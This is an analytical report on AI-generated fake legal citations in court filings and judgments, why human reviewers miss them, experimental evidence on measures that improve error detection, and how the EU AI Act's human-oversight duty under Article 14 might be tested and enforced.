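In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), a barrister cited cases that didn't exist, and apparently nobody else reviewed the citations before Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed her, relied on them. The law centre did not normally verify barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to its staff that a barrister would cite nonexistent cases. The barrister said that nobody checked her written work, although her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision.

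After the council's solicitor reported that he could not find the cases, the law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies but never received any. She drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The law centre's chief executive, a solicitor who trusted her, approved the reply despite the warning, on the sole condition that "me" and "I" be changed to "we".

It isn't certain that AI wrote any of the grounds. The barrister denied using it for her research, then suggested that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The court thought she had either deliberately included fake citations or used generative AI and untruthfully denied it. Only the second would be a failure to review AI output. In either case, a search of the National Archives' free case-law website would have shown that the citations were fake.

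The Court of Florence dealt with a similar failure in an order of 14 March 2025 in an intellectual property dispute. A company's brief cited non-existent rulings of Italy's Court of Cassation. Its lawyer said that a colleague at the firm had found them with ChatGPT, without the lawyer's knowledge, and admitted not checking them. The court declined to order damages for abusive litigation. Like other tools for preparing briefs, the chatbot would probably fall outside Article 14 of the AI Act.

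### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, filed an emergency motion with invented or incorrect citations in a New York bankruptcy case. Unlike Mata's lawyers, who could say that they had misunderstood a new technology, the firm already had two compulsory training modules on AI and an office manual that told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything".

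The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the errors, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) dates Sullivan & Cromwell's letter of apology to 18 April. A schedule attached to the letter lists roughly 40 corrections across several documents. The errors include wrong page references and quotations that do not appear in the cited cases.

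Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) quotes the firm's explanation that the people who prepared the motion had not followed its AI policy. The firm said its separate process for reviewing citations, whatever their origin, "did not identify the inaccurate citations generated by AI".

This case is more informative than the others because a review seems to have taken place and failed. The quoted passages leave out who did the review, how long it took and whether anyone opened the cited cases. The review was probably incomplete, since a reviewer who checked every quotation against its source should have noticed the added words. The deadline may have contributed, since this was an emergency motion.

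The review also missed errors that the firm attributed at least partly to manual work, so it may have been weak in general rather than because the reviewers trusted AI. Above the Law suggests that people edit more lightly when AI is involved. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from this incident without the firm's miss rate on motions written without AI.

After the errors came to light, the firm reviewed all its filings in the matter again. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm found no other errors that it believed to be AI-related.

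### Two withdrawn court orders

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists problems in the rulings, including misquoted state law, invented quotations attributed to defendants and references to people who did not appear in the case.

In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT to research an opinion in a securities case. The judge wrote to the federal courts' administrative office that the intern did this without permission or disclosure, and that chambers policy prohibited it (Neals, 2025). In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. The judge in that case called the cause "a lapse in human oversight" in a letter (Wingate, 2025).

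Both judges said that every draft normally went through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verified, but that staff had published an early draft before this review. The parties' lawyers then pointed out the mistakes.

If the letters are right, the normal review never happened. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that the judges signed the rulings. If that includes the versions they withdrew, each judge signed a draft that he had not read closely, or had not read at all. The letters do not explain how this happened.

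Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff print the cited cases and attach them to the final version. Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written policy and added to his review process. A judge can inspect Wingate's printouts, and a missing one would reveal an invented case, but they would not stop a clerk from misreading a real case.

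In European terms, both incidents resemble the judge's unofficial chatbot, which Article 14 would probably not cover.

### Was there a review to fail?

The table sorts the cases by what people checked before the first filing or publication.

| Case | Checking | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mata, signing lawyer | Read for style, opened no cases | Cursory review |
| Mata, drafting lawyer | Confirmed two cases, may already have failed to find another | Cursory review |
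| Ayinde | Law centre checked no citations, barrister's own checks unclear | Apparently no review |
| Florence | Lawyer did not check a colleague's citations | No review |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Citation review missed AI errors and others | Review of unknown quality |
| Two withdrawn orders | Staff published drafts before the usual review | No review, on the judges' account |

None of these cases documents a careful review that failed. One reason is that careful reviewers probably catch most invented cases, since looking up the citation is usually enough. Another is that the errors they miss are likely to be subtle ones that the opponent and the judge miss too.

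The absence of such cases therefore cannot prove that careful review works, but it does suggest that the main problem with invented citations is getting someone to open the source. Opposing lawyers noticed the errors in Mata, Ayinde and the Sullivan & Cromwell motion. In a five-page reply, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not locate. They were no better able to spot the errors than Mata's lawyers, but they had a reason to doubt the other side's brief.

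Several of the failures involved trust between people. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, the law centre on its barrister, and the lawyer in Florence on a colleague. None of them had used the tool, so an on-screen warning about automation bias would not have reached them, although they could have stopped the filings.

### What the court record leaves out

Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases. He may be right, but judging whether 2,334 cases is a lot requires knowing how many filings people prepared with AI. Nobody has that number, because most lawyers don't have to disclose their use of AI and unchallenged filings attract no attention.

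Even a complete count of AI-assisted filings would not give a detection rate, because court records do not show the errors that lawyers corrected before filing. Suppose that the 361 US lawyer cases from 2026 were all the cases in which an AI error survived review. The court record would be the same whether AI drafts had originally contained errors in 722 cases, of which lawyers corrected half, or in 36,100 cases, of which they corrected 99%.

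Many errors that survive review never enter the database. An error is included only if the opponent or the judge notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. His coverage of the United States is better because court information is easier to obtain there. The number of entries from a European country may therefore depend as much on how it publishes judgments as on how its lawyers work.

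The selection also favours errors that are easy to prove. An opponent can show in a sentence that a cited case does not exist, whereas a slightly overstated holding invites an argument about interpretation. Demir's count showed that the database contains many real cases cited for something they do not support, but courts may have found some of these because invented cases prompted them to check. Charlotin's entry for Mata lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones, and a judge who has found a fabricated case has good reason to check every other citation. An omitted authority is unlikely to appear in the database, since a court that notices the omission cannot easily tell whether AI contributed to it.

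The record also lacks the detail needed to compare tools. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers listed the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT was the most common named tool, but roughly 30 to 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers. Nobody can calculate which product leads to more errors without knowing how many lawyers use each one.

Finally, a false citation in a filing does not always mean that the lawyer failed to notice it. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who found false citations after filing but before the hearing, did not alert the judge and falsely blamed an intern. Colorado suspended him.

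### Surveys of lawyers and judges

AI use is now so common that the database can represent only a small part of it. Hicks cites a 2026 industry report in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools at work. In a Law360 Pulse survey that summer, 96% of summer associates (law students who work temporarily at firms) said they had used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. These students often do the first round of research, so even a partner who avoids AI may be reviewing its output.

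Figures for judges are harder to interpret. The Pakistani judges who reported regular AI use without JudgeGPT had volunteered for a course on technology, so they may have been unusually interested in it. Surveys of judges can also miss what their staff do. Neals banned generative AI from legal research in his chambers, so he could have truthfully said in a June 2025 survey that he did not allow it, even though his intern was using ChatGPT.

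These surveys measure how many people use AI, not how they check its output. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts as a user, as does someone who files its legal research without reading it.

Interviews can examine the review process in more detail, but few address this question. The public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* explained which errors they found hard to detect. They could describe only errors they had eventually noticed, so lawyers cannot reliably tell an interviewer how often they miss AI errors.

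### Verification drift

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, proposed the term "verification drift" for a user's gradual loss of caution while reading AI output. The user is suspicious at first but comes to think further checking is unnecessary because the output sounds confident and looks polished.

The idea comes from an assignment in which law students wrote a policy submission to government on self-driving vehicles. Alimardani encouraged them to use AI, gave them practical exercises in checking its output, and required them to include a note on how they had used it. Of the 72 students, 28 allowed him to study their work, according to *The siren's song of GenAI*, his account for Australian lawyers in LSJ.

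Several students had included false information despite the training. Completely invented sources were rare. More often, a student cited a real source for something it did not contain. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars from urban areas, but the source made this claim only about shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another correctly reported that self-driving haul trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material, but added a period, 2021–22, that the source did not mention.

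These are examples of errors that remain when nobody checks a claim against its source. *Borderline disaster* (Alimardani, 2025), the paper on the study, concludes that instruction and guided practice may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

The evidence for drift itself is much weaker. Alimardani offers it as one possible explanation, and he studied finished assignments, which cannot show whether a student ever started checking or when she stopped. Students may have run out of time or decided that a minor statistic was not worth checking. Some may have checked and misread the source. The study also had no comparison group working without AI, and students misquote sources even when they don't use it.

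Drift resembles complacency, except that Alimardani attributes it partly to the writing. Researchers could help test his idea with a computer log of the sources lawyers open. If drift occurs, lawyers should open fewer sources towards the end of a memo than at the beginning, even when the researchers put the claims in random order. Tiredness would produce the same pattern, so a comparison group would need to review an equally long draft in plainer prose.

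In *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Legg, McNamara and Alimardani use both automation bias and verification drift to explain why lawyers and self-represented litigants file fake law. Drift doesn't fit Mata well because Schwartz, by his own account, had never suspected that ChatGPT could invent cases, so he had no initial caution to lose. It could fit the Sullivan & Cromwell motion better, because the firm had trained its lawyers to distrust AI, but the firm's published explanation doesn't show that they started out careful.

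### Reported checking is not observed checking

Lawyers and judges have reasons to describe their checking inaccurately. In a survey, lawyers may overstate how much they check because professional rules require checking. In court, a lawyer who has cited a fake case may prefer to appear naive. A statement such as "I trusted the machine" may be true, but it is also a defence, because judges punish dishonesty more heavily than carelessness. Vaquill notes that in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

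People can also be honestly mistaken about their own checking, like the pilots with phantom memories in Mosier's simulator. A lawyer could remember opening a judgment when she had read only the tool's summary.

Alimardani's own experience of marking student assignments comes closer to an observation. On ordinary reading, he overlooked several plausible inaccuracies, which he found only when he spent several hours on each assignment for the study, comparing every claim with its source. He does not say how many he missed, and he was marking students' work instead of preparing a document to sign. But he knew that the students had used AI, had taught them about its errors and was reading to assess their work. He believes he would probably have missed many of the problems without the study.

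## Which measures make reviewers catch more errors

Comparing every claim with its source, as Alimardani did, is slow. Most measures that researchers have tested aim to make people check this way more often or more quickly. Several helped, but many people still accepted wrong answers even with the best ones. No published experiment seems to have tested these measures on lawyers or judges reviewing AI drafts, so their value in legal work can only be inferred from other tasks.

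*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle false answers from AI systems. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and changing a decision because of what the check finds. A warning might make a lawyer doubt a citation without getting her to read the case. Most of the experiments recorded only people's final decisions, so it is often unclear why a measure worked or failed.

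### Warnings

Under the AI Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, and a warning is the easiest way to remind them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment that tested such warnings. The researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and handles complex maths poorly, then gave them tasks of both kinds.

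Warned students were significantly more likely to check the source summaries. The warning had no significant effect on whether students checked the maths problems, which they rarely did. Some said they already trusted AI with maths, and some said the time limit, which imitated a real deadline, made them check less. The article gives no checking rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. If ChatGPT's maths answers were right, students may have lost little by not checking them.

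Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, measured errors rather than checking. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples with help from an AI that was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples. They misclassified 29% of these ten when told nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% when told it was 80% correct, and 13% when told it was 20% wrong. Only the difference between the group told nothing and the group told "20% wrong" was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted trials.

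People in the uninformed group later estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. Like the students in Skitka's flight simulator, they followed many of the machine's mistakes despite knowing roughly how often it failed.

Vicente and Matute then tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. It reduced errors from about 30% to 17% in an experiment with 198 people. When they repeated the experiment with 243 people, the warning made no clear difference while the AI gave advice, and warned participants made more errors than people working without AI.

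*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable result for a disclaimer. About 400 online participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, received advice from GPT-4o and answered again. A one-sentence disclaimer reminding them to verify the advice raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 44% to 56%, and they followed correct advice slightly more often. On a second task, estimating quantities from pictures, the disclaimer did not clearly improve their judgment. Each person saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore it.

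*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. Warning people in advance lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. A standard disclaimer had no effect, but correcting the misinformation afterwards helped.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising, and they improved people's checking in three domains. A law firm could therefore replace "AI can make mistakes" with "this tool often leaves out relevant state laws". The firm would first need to know the tool's error pattern, which few firms can measure themselves.

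This evidence gives some support to the Act's emphasis on awareness, but little to the idea that a permanent on-screen notice is enough. Providers could also experiment with how they state the accuracy figures that Article 15 requires. Writing "wrong in 20% of cases" is as easy as writing "80% accurate", although Vicente and Matute's results cannot confirm that the first wording works better.

### Training that includes failures

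A trainee who has accepted a machine's mistake may remember it better than a written warning. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people in the simulated spacecraft described earlier. Participants whose aid had failed during training later checked significantly more of the readings needed to confirm its diagnoses, though still not all of them.

In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably the best support for awareness as a remedy. The difference makes sense because a trained person knows to check a machine's recommendation but has no claim to check when the machine makes none. For a lawyer, such training should help more with a misstated holding than with a missing case.

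Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends practice with deliberate errors in its non-binding guide to Article 14. A provider can build in a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses this mode when testing the system and training staff, and analyses how staff respond. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to identify the mistake and give the correct dose. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because planted errors could cause real harm in live use. The guide offers no experimental evidence that the exercise works.

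A court could use the same idea by giving judges practice drafts with an overstated holding, an outdated statute and a missing precedent. Experienced lawyers would have to spend time preparing the drafts, and the examples would need updating as the tool's errors changed. The drafts should also contain plenty of sound but unfamiliar citations. Vicente and Matute note that people who see an AI fail early may become too reluctant to use it, so trainers should count both the errors judges miss and the correct passages they reject.

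Ordinary courses do not replace this practice. The physicians in the planted-error trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when the advice was flawed, and nobody measured whether the JudgeGPT course helped Pakistani judges catch more errors.

### Accountability and feedback

People who expect to answer for a decision have more reason to check it. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect depended on what the students were accountable for, so accountability does not necessarily reduce errors.

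A lawyer who signs a brief is accountable for its accuracy, but her firm may also judge her on how quickly she writes it. A court that publishes the number of cases each judge completes, without checking the quality of the judgments, gives judges a similar reason to hurry.

According to Scientific American, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave participants cash rewards for correct answers and feedback on each item. Both measures reduced people's deference to faulty AI, but neither eliminated it.

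Lawyers already have a strong financial incentive to catch errors, because a sanction can cost them thousands of dollars and damage their reputation. But they get little feedback on their reviews, so a lawyer who misses an overstated holding may never find out and could reasonably conclude that her quick reviews are working. A firm could have a colleague fully recheck one in 20 AI-assisted memos and tell the reviewer which errors she missed. If each recheck took four hours, this would add an average of 12 minutes per memo.

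Accountability can make a careful person more careful, but even prompt and painful feedback sometimes fails to make someone check the cases they cite. Scientific American reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer in April after he cited a made-up precedent. When told about it, he promised it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

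### A second reviewer

Working in pairs did not help people catch more errors in Skitka's experiment, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs were about as likely as the individuals to miss events that the automated aid did not announce and to follow its wrong directions. One possible reason is that each partner assumed the other was watching.

The pairs worked on the task together, so the result does not rule out a benefit from separate reviews. If two lawyers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. In practice, both are likely to miss the errors that look most plausible, so the gain would be smaller. It could disappear if the second lawyer knows that a trusted colleague has already approved the draft.

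Separate checks avoid some of this problem. Article 14 requires them for biometric matches, and Judge Wingate now requires them of his clerks. A law firm could keep its checks separate by giving the second reviewer a copy without the first reviewer's comments.

The main drawback of a second full review is that it doubles the time spent. Dividing the work by type of error would take less time. One lawyer could open the cited cases while another, who has not seen the draft, looks for authorities that should be in it. This would improve the chance of finding omissions, but only one lawyer would check each citation.

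### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Seeing an AI's answer can shape how a reviewer thinks about the question. Designers can reduce this influence with cognitive forcing, a step that makes reviewers think before they accept an answer. Reviewers might have to commit to their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, or wait for the suggestion to appear.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several such steps with 199 online participants. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations and was wrong a quarter of the time. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to replace.

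| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps recovered a little less than half of the accuracy people lost by using it. The figures combine several designs, so they do not isolate the effect of deciding first, but the designs did not differ significantly from one another.

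Average accuracy was almost the same with the two AI systems (top row). People with a forcing step did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. An office that tested both systems and measured only average accuracy would see no reason to choose the one that helped reviewers catch more errors.

Users' opinions would also be a misleading guide to which measures help reviewers catch errors. Participants found the systems with forcing steps more complex, and those who said they would like to use a system frequently tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A vendor that designs for customer satisfaction may therefore remove the steps that help people notice mistakes.

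Later results with language models suggest that deciding before seeing the advice gives limited protection. All of Bo's participants answered before they saw GPT-4o's advice, but without any added measure, they still switched to wrong advice in 56% of the cases where it conflicted with their first answer. The questions were very hard, and only 36% of first answers were right. Because everyone answered first, the experiment cannot show how many more would have followed the advice if they had seen it immediately. No newer experiment with language models seems to have made that comparison.

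A judge could use this method by reading the file and, before opening the draft, noting a provisional outcome, her main reasons and the authorities she expects it to cite. She would then have her own answer to compare with the draft, which a reviewer of a finished draft usually lacks. If the draft reached a different result or left out an authority on her list, she would know what to investigate.

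This could take an hour or more in a difficult case, which reduces the time the tool saves. It also works poorly when she does not know the relevant law, though she could at least list the legal questions the draft has to answer and later check that it answers them.

### Explanations and links to sources

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors if it makes the answer easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which people decide whether to use AI advice carefully by weighing the effort against the benefit. According to this research, easily digestible explanations reduce over-reliance. A long argument probably won't if checking it takes as much work as answering the original question.

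Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and source links with 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI's answers were right half the time. The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

| What the AI provided | AI wrong | AI right |
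|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. Sources helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but much less when the AI also gave an explanation. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw both did hardly better than those who saw only the answer. This is a problem for legal research tools, which usually provide both.

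However, dropping the explanations would not always be sensible. Based on the figures in the table, people with only the sources would do better overall only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the explanations' help on correct answers outweighs their harm on wrong ones if both matter equally, which they usually don't in a court filing.

Participants opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where the AI offered any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore suggests that the sources may have helped more through their credibility than through their content.

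Kim's figures suggest that reading the linked sources also mattered. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 19.5% of the time without links, 24.2% when they had links but opened none, and 37.0% when they opened at least one. The quarter of cases in which people opened a source account for slightly more than half of the improvement. People who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so opening them may not have caused all of the difference.

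Even people who opened a source still accepted the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time, and they spent about twice as long on the question as people who ignored the links. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but participants had to find the relevant fact in them.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which made the error easier to notice. The one about Brazil answered yes, but gave the country's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Readers could see the contradiction without opening a link. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the wrong explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

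A legal tool could make checking easier by showing the exact passage from a judgment beside the claim it supposedly supports. This should work better than a link to the first page of a 60-page judgment. The tool should copy the passage from a legal database, because a passage generated by the model could repeat an error in the claim. A reviewer would also need the surrounding text, since a quotation can be accurate and still leave out an exception in the next paragraph.

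### Marking uncertain passages

If a tool could mark the claims most likely to be wrong, a lawyer could focus on checking those. Bo and colleagues tested this by highlighting words that GPT-4o had generated with low probability. They also tested advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so that participants had to work out the answer themselves. The table gives the results for the law school admission questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

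| Added to the advice | Rejected wrong advice | Followed correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 66% |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 63% | 58% |

Highlighting and implied answers both significantly increased how often participants rejected wrong advice. Both also seem to have made them reject correct advice more often, although those differences could be due to chance. Participants took longer with either measure. They rated the advice as less helpful with any of the three measures, and highlighting also made them think it was less accurate.

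Whether highlighting is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful, the figures in the table imply that highlighting is worthwhile only when at least 44% of the conflicting advice is wrong. If following wrong advice is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 7%. For a filed brief, it may be reasonable to treat following wrong advice as much more harmful, because a lawyer who doubts a correct citation can usually resolve the doubt by looking it up.

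A field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture had more encouraging results. It used labels to mark possible errors and omissions in AI-generated text. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the labels directed users' attention to those places without reducing efficiency. The omission labels are especially relevant to lawyers, because an ordinary link or highlight can only point to something already in the draft.

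However, in an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI's displayed confidence was high, even though they generally gave AI predictions too little weight. Readers of a legal draft may also assume that unmarked text is safe, just as some clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction to mean that a condition was absent. A model can also assign high confidence to a rule that a court has since overturned.

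### Automatic citation checks

Software can look up every citation in a brief, whereas human reviewers may tire or assume that a colleague has already done it. Williams describes citation checking as a well-defined task for which lawyers already have adequate tools. A simple database search should expose nearly all invented cases if the database covers the relevant court. Checking whether a real case supports a claim is harder, and the AI checkers that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested on excerpts from briefs made many mistakes.

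No experiment seems to have measured how lawyers perform with such a checker. Suppose a lawyer catches 70% of errors on her own and the checker catches 84%. If she keeps checking as before and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch about 95%. If she opens only the citations that the checker flags, they will catch at most 84%. A lawyer who catches 90% on her own would do worse if she used the checker this way.

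An AI checker can also rely too heavily on another program's output. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked AI models to look for security flaws in code and gave them an analysis program's notes, some of which were false. False assurances that the code contained a safety check reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Prompt instructions did not reliably solve the problem, but checking each note separately raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. The gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

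Legal checkers may behave differently, but a cautious firm would have its checker compare each claim with the source separately, without showing the checker a note that the drafting tool has already verified the citations.

Relying on a checker may also weaken people's skills. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study of 67 people, in which those who relied on AI to verify facts became worse at detecting misinformation without it. The study was small and concerned news, but a junior lawyer who never checks a citation herself could plausibly have the same problem.

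### Invented citations and bad reasoning

No single measure suits every kind of error in a legal draft. The pairings in this table are inferred from the experiments and from what a reviewer needs to see to find each error.

| Error | Most promising measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Automatic database search | The database may not cover the court |
| False quotation | Automatic comparison with the original | An exact quotation can still mislead |
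| Real case that does not support the claim | Source passage beside each claim | People may read it and still accept the claim |
| Outdated law | Automatic search for later changes | No warning may look like proof that the law is current |
| Missing authority | Separate research before reading the draft | It repeats much of the tool's work |
| Weak reasoning | Provisional answer, then a separate second review | It takes time, and nobody has tested it on legal drafts |

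Warnings, training and accountability could help with any of these errors if they persuade a lawyer to do the necessary work. They are most likely to succeed with invented cases, because checking that a case exists takes only a quick search. For missing authorities, the New York City Bar Association's advice to supplement AI research with human research is more useful than a warning, but much more expensive.

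Of these tests, Bo's logic questions are the most like reviewing an argument, because participants had to judge whether the AI's reasoning supported its answer. Even with the measures that worked best against wrong advice, participants followed that advice in more than a third of the cases where it conflicted with their own answer. Lawyers should be better at such questions than the general public, but a flawed argument may be harder to notice in a long draft than in a short test question.

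## Whether the AI Act's oversight duty can be tested and enforced

A court could adopt several of these measures and still not know whether its judges catch the errors in AI drafts. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, but no finished technical standard explains how to test this. Authorities will probably find the duty easier to enforce if they ask how many errors reviewers catch, rather than try to establish what the reviewers were aware of.

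### Proving that a reviewer was unaware

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. There is little explanation in the legislative history for why the bias was included. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on people's excessive confidence in AI, but the final recitals omit that reference.

One difficulty is that the provider has the explicit duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but the court controls many of the bias's causes, such as workload. Laux and Ruschemeier think Articles 14 and 26 can plausibly be read together, so that the court's duty to choose competent overseers includes making them aware of the bias as far as the court controls its causes. This reading would reduce the mismatch, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

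Awareness is also an inner state, though courts do establish inner states, such as intent in criminal cases. A vendor could argue that it only has to enable awareness and has complied once it displays a warning, but Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument because Article 14 requires effective oversight. On their reading, a warning that fails to make anyone aware does not meet the duty, and the vendor could be fined. Under Article 99, such fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far it can fine public authorities, so a court might face no fine.

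The AI Act's word "effectively" seems better read as requiring that a system's design actually help overseers succeed, since a design that reliably fails to help them can hardly make effective oversight possible. This reading leaves open how much success is enough. A vendor could argue that the word describes what the design has to make possible and does not guarantee that overseers succeed. The Act also requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

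If automation bias is evidence that a vendor or court has failed in its duty, someone has to prove that the bias occurred, and a single decision rarely shows this. An authority could recreate the review as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that to cost too much in most cases. A standard psychological test would be cheaper. They are also cautious about this option, because psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test of unconscious bias, predicts behaviour.

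They conclude that expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. A psychologist could examine the instructions that reviewers received and the time stamps on their decisions. If a judge approved a draft with 25 citations after four minutes, the expert could say with some confidence that the judge had not read the cases. This would establish that the judge checked the draft poorly, although the draft might still have been correct.

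Finally, it can be hard to know the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a vendor treats its hiring tool as fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An overseer might still consider this fair, because one more woman would make the rates equal and EU discrimination law does not rely on such a fixed ratio.

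Judgments are even harder to assess, because only another legal procedure can establish that an outcome was wrong. But judges can agree that a quoted statute was no longer in force even when they disagree about who should win.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to update their methods as evidence accumulates. A vendor could no longer rely on a general on-screen warning if experiments kept finding that such warnings do little. But the research is unsettled, so a small vendor might struggle to know what the standard required. Laux and Ruschemeier think it would be best to test each oversight arrangement, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require this, so they suggest a checklist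 verified by psychologists as an alternative.

### Checklists and experiments

A checklist can show that an organisation has taken certain steps without showing that they worked. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of checklist items: the overseer has been told about over-reliance, she has had adequate training, and the system has a stop button. The physicians in the planted-error trial would probably have passed the training item.

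Alternatively, testers could have overseers work with the system for a set period and record whether they notice and correct its errors. Langer and colleagues recognise that this takes money and expertise in running experiments. Results from one setting may not apply in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. For draft judgments, this approach can fail because a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. A court with a complete training register would have no reason to run the experiment that might reveal a problem. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can justify it afterwards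 as the best available.

### What the standards and Spain's guidance ask for

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards to turn its general requirements into engineering practice. If a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider complies with the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready.

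That standard, EN 18286, mainly helps providers meet Article 17, which requires them to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A vendor could follow the standard fully without gaining any presumption that judges can oversee its product effectively.

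The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, and DIN, Germany's standards body, accepted public comments on it until 7 October. The draft's contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The second suggests that the drafters consider the bias testable. However, both clauses fit on a single page, while remote biometric identification gets more than two, so the draft is unlikely to contain a detailed test method.

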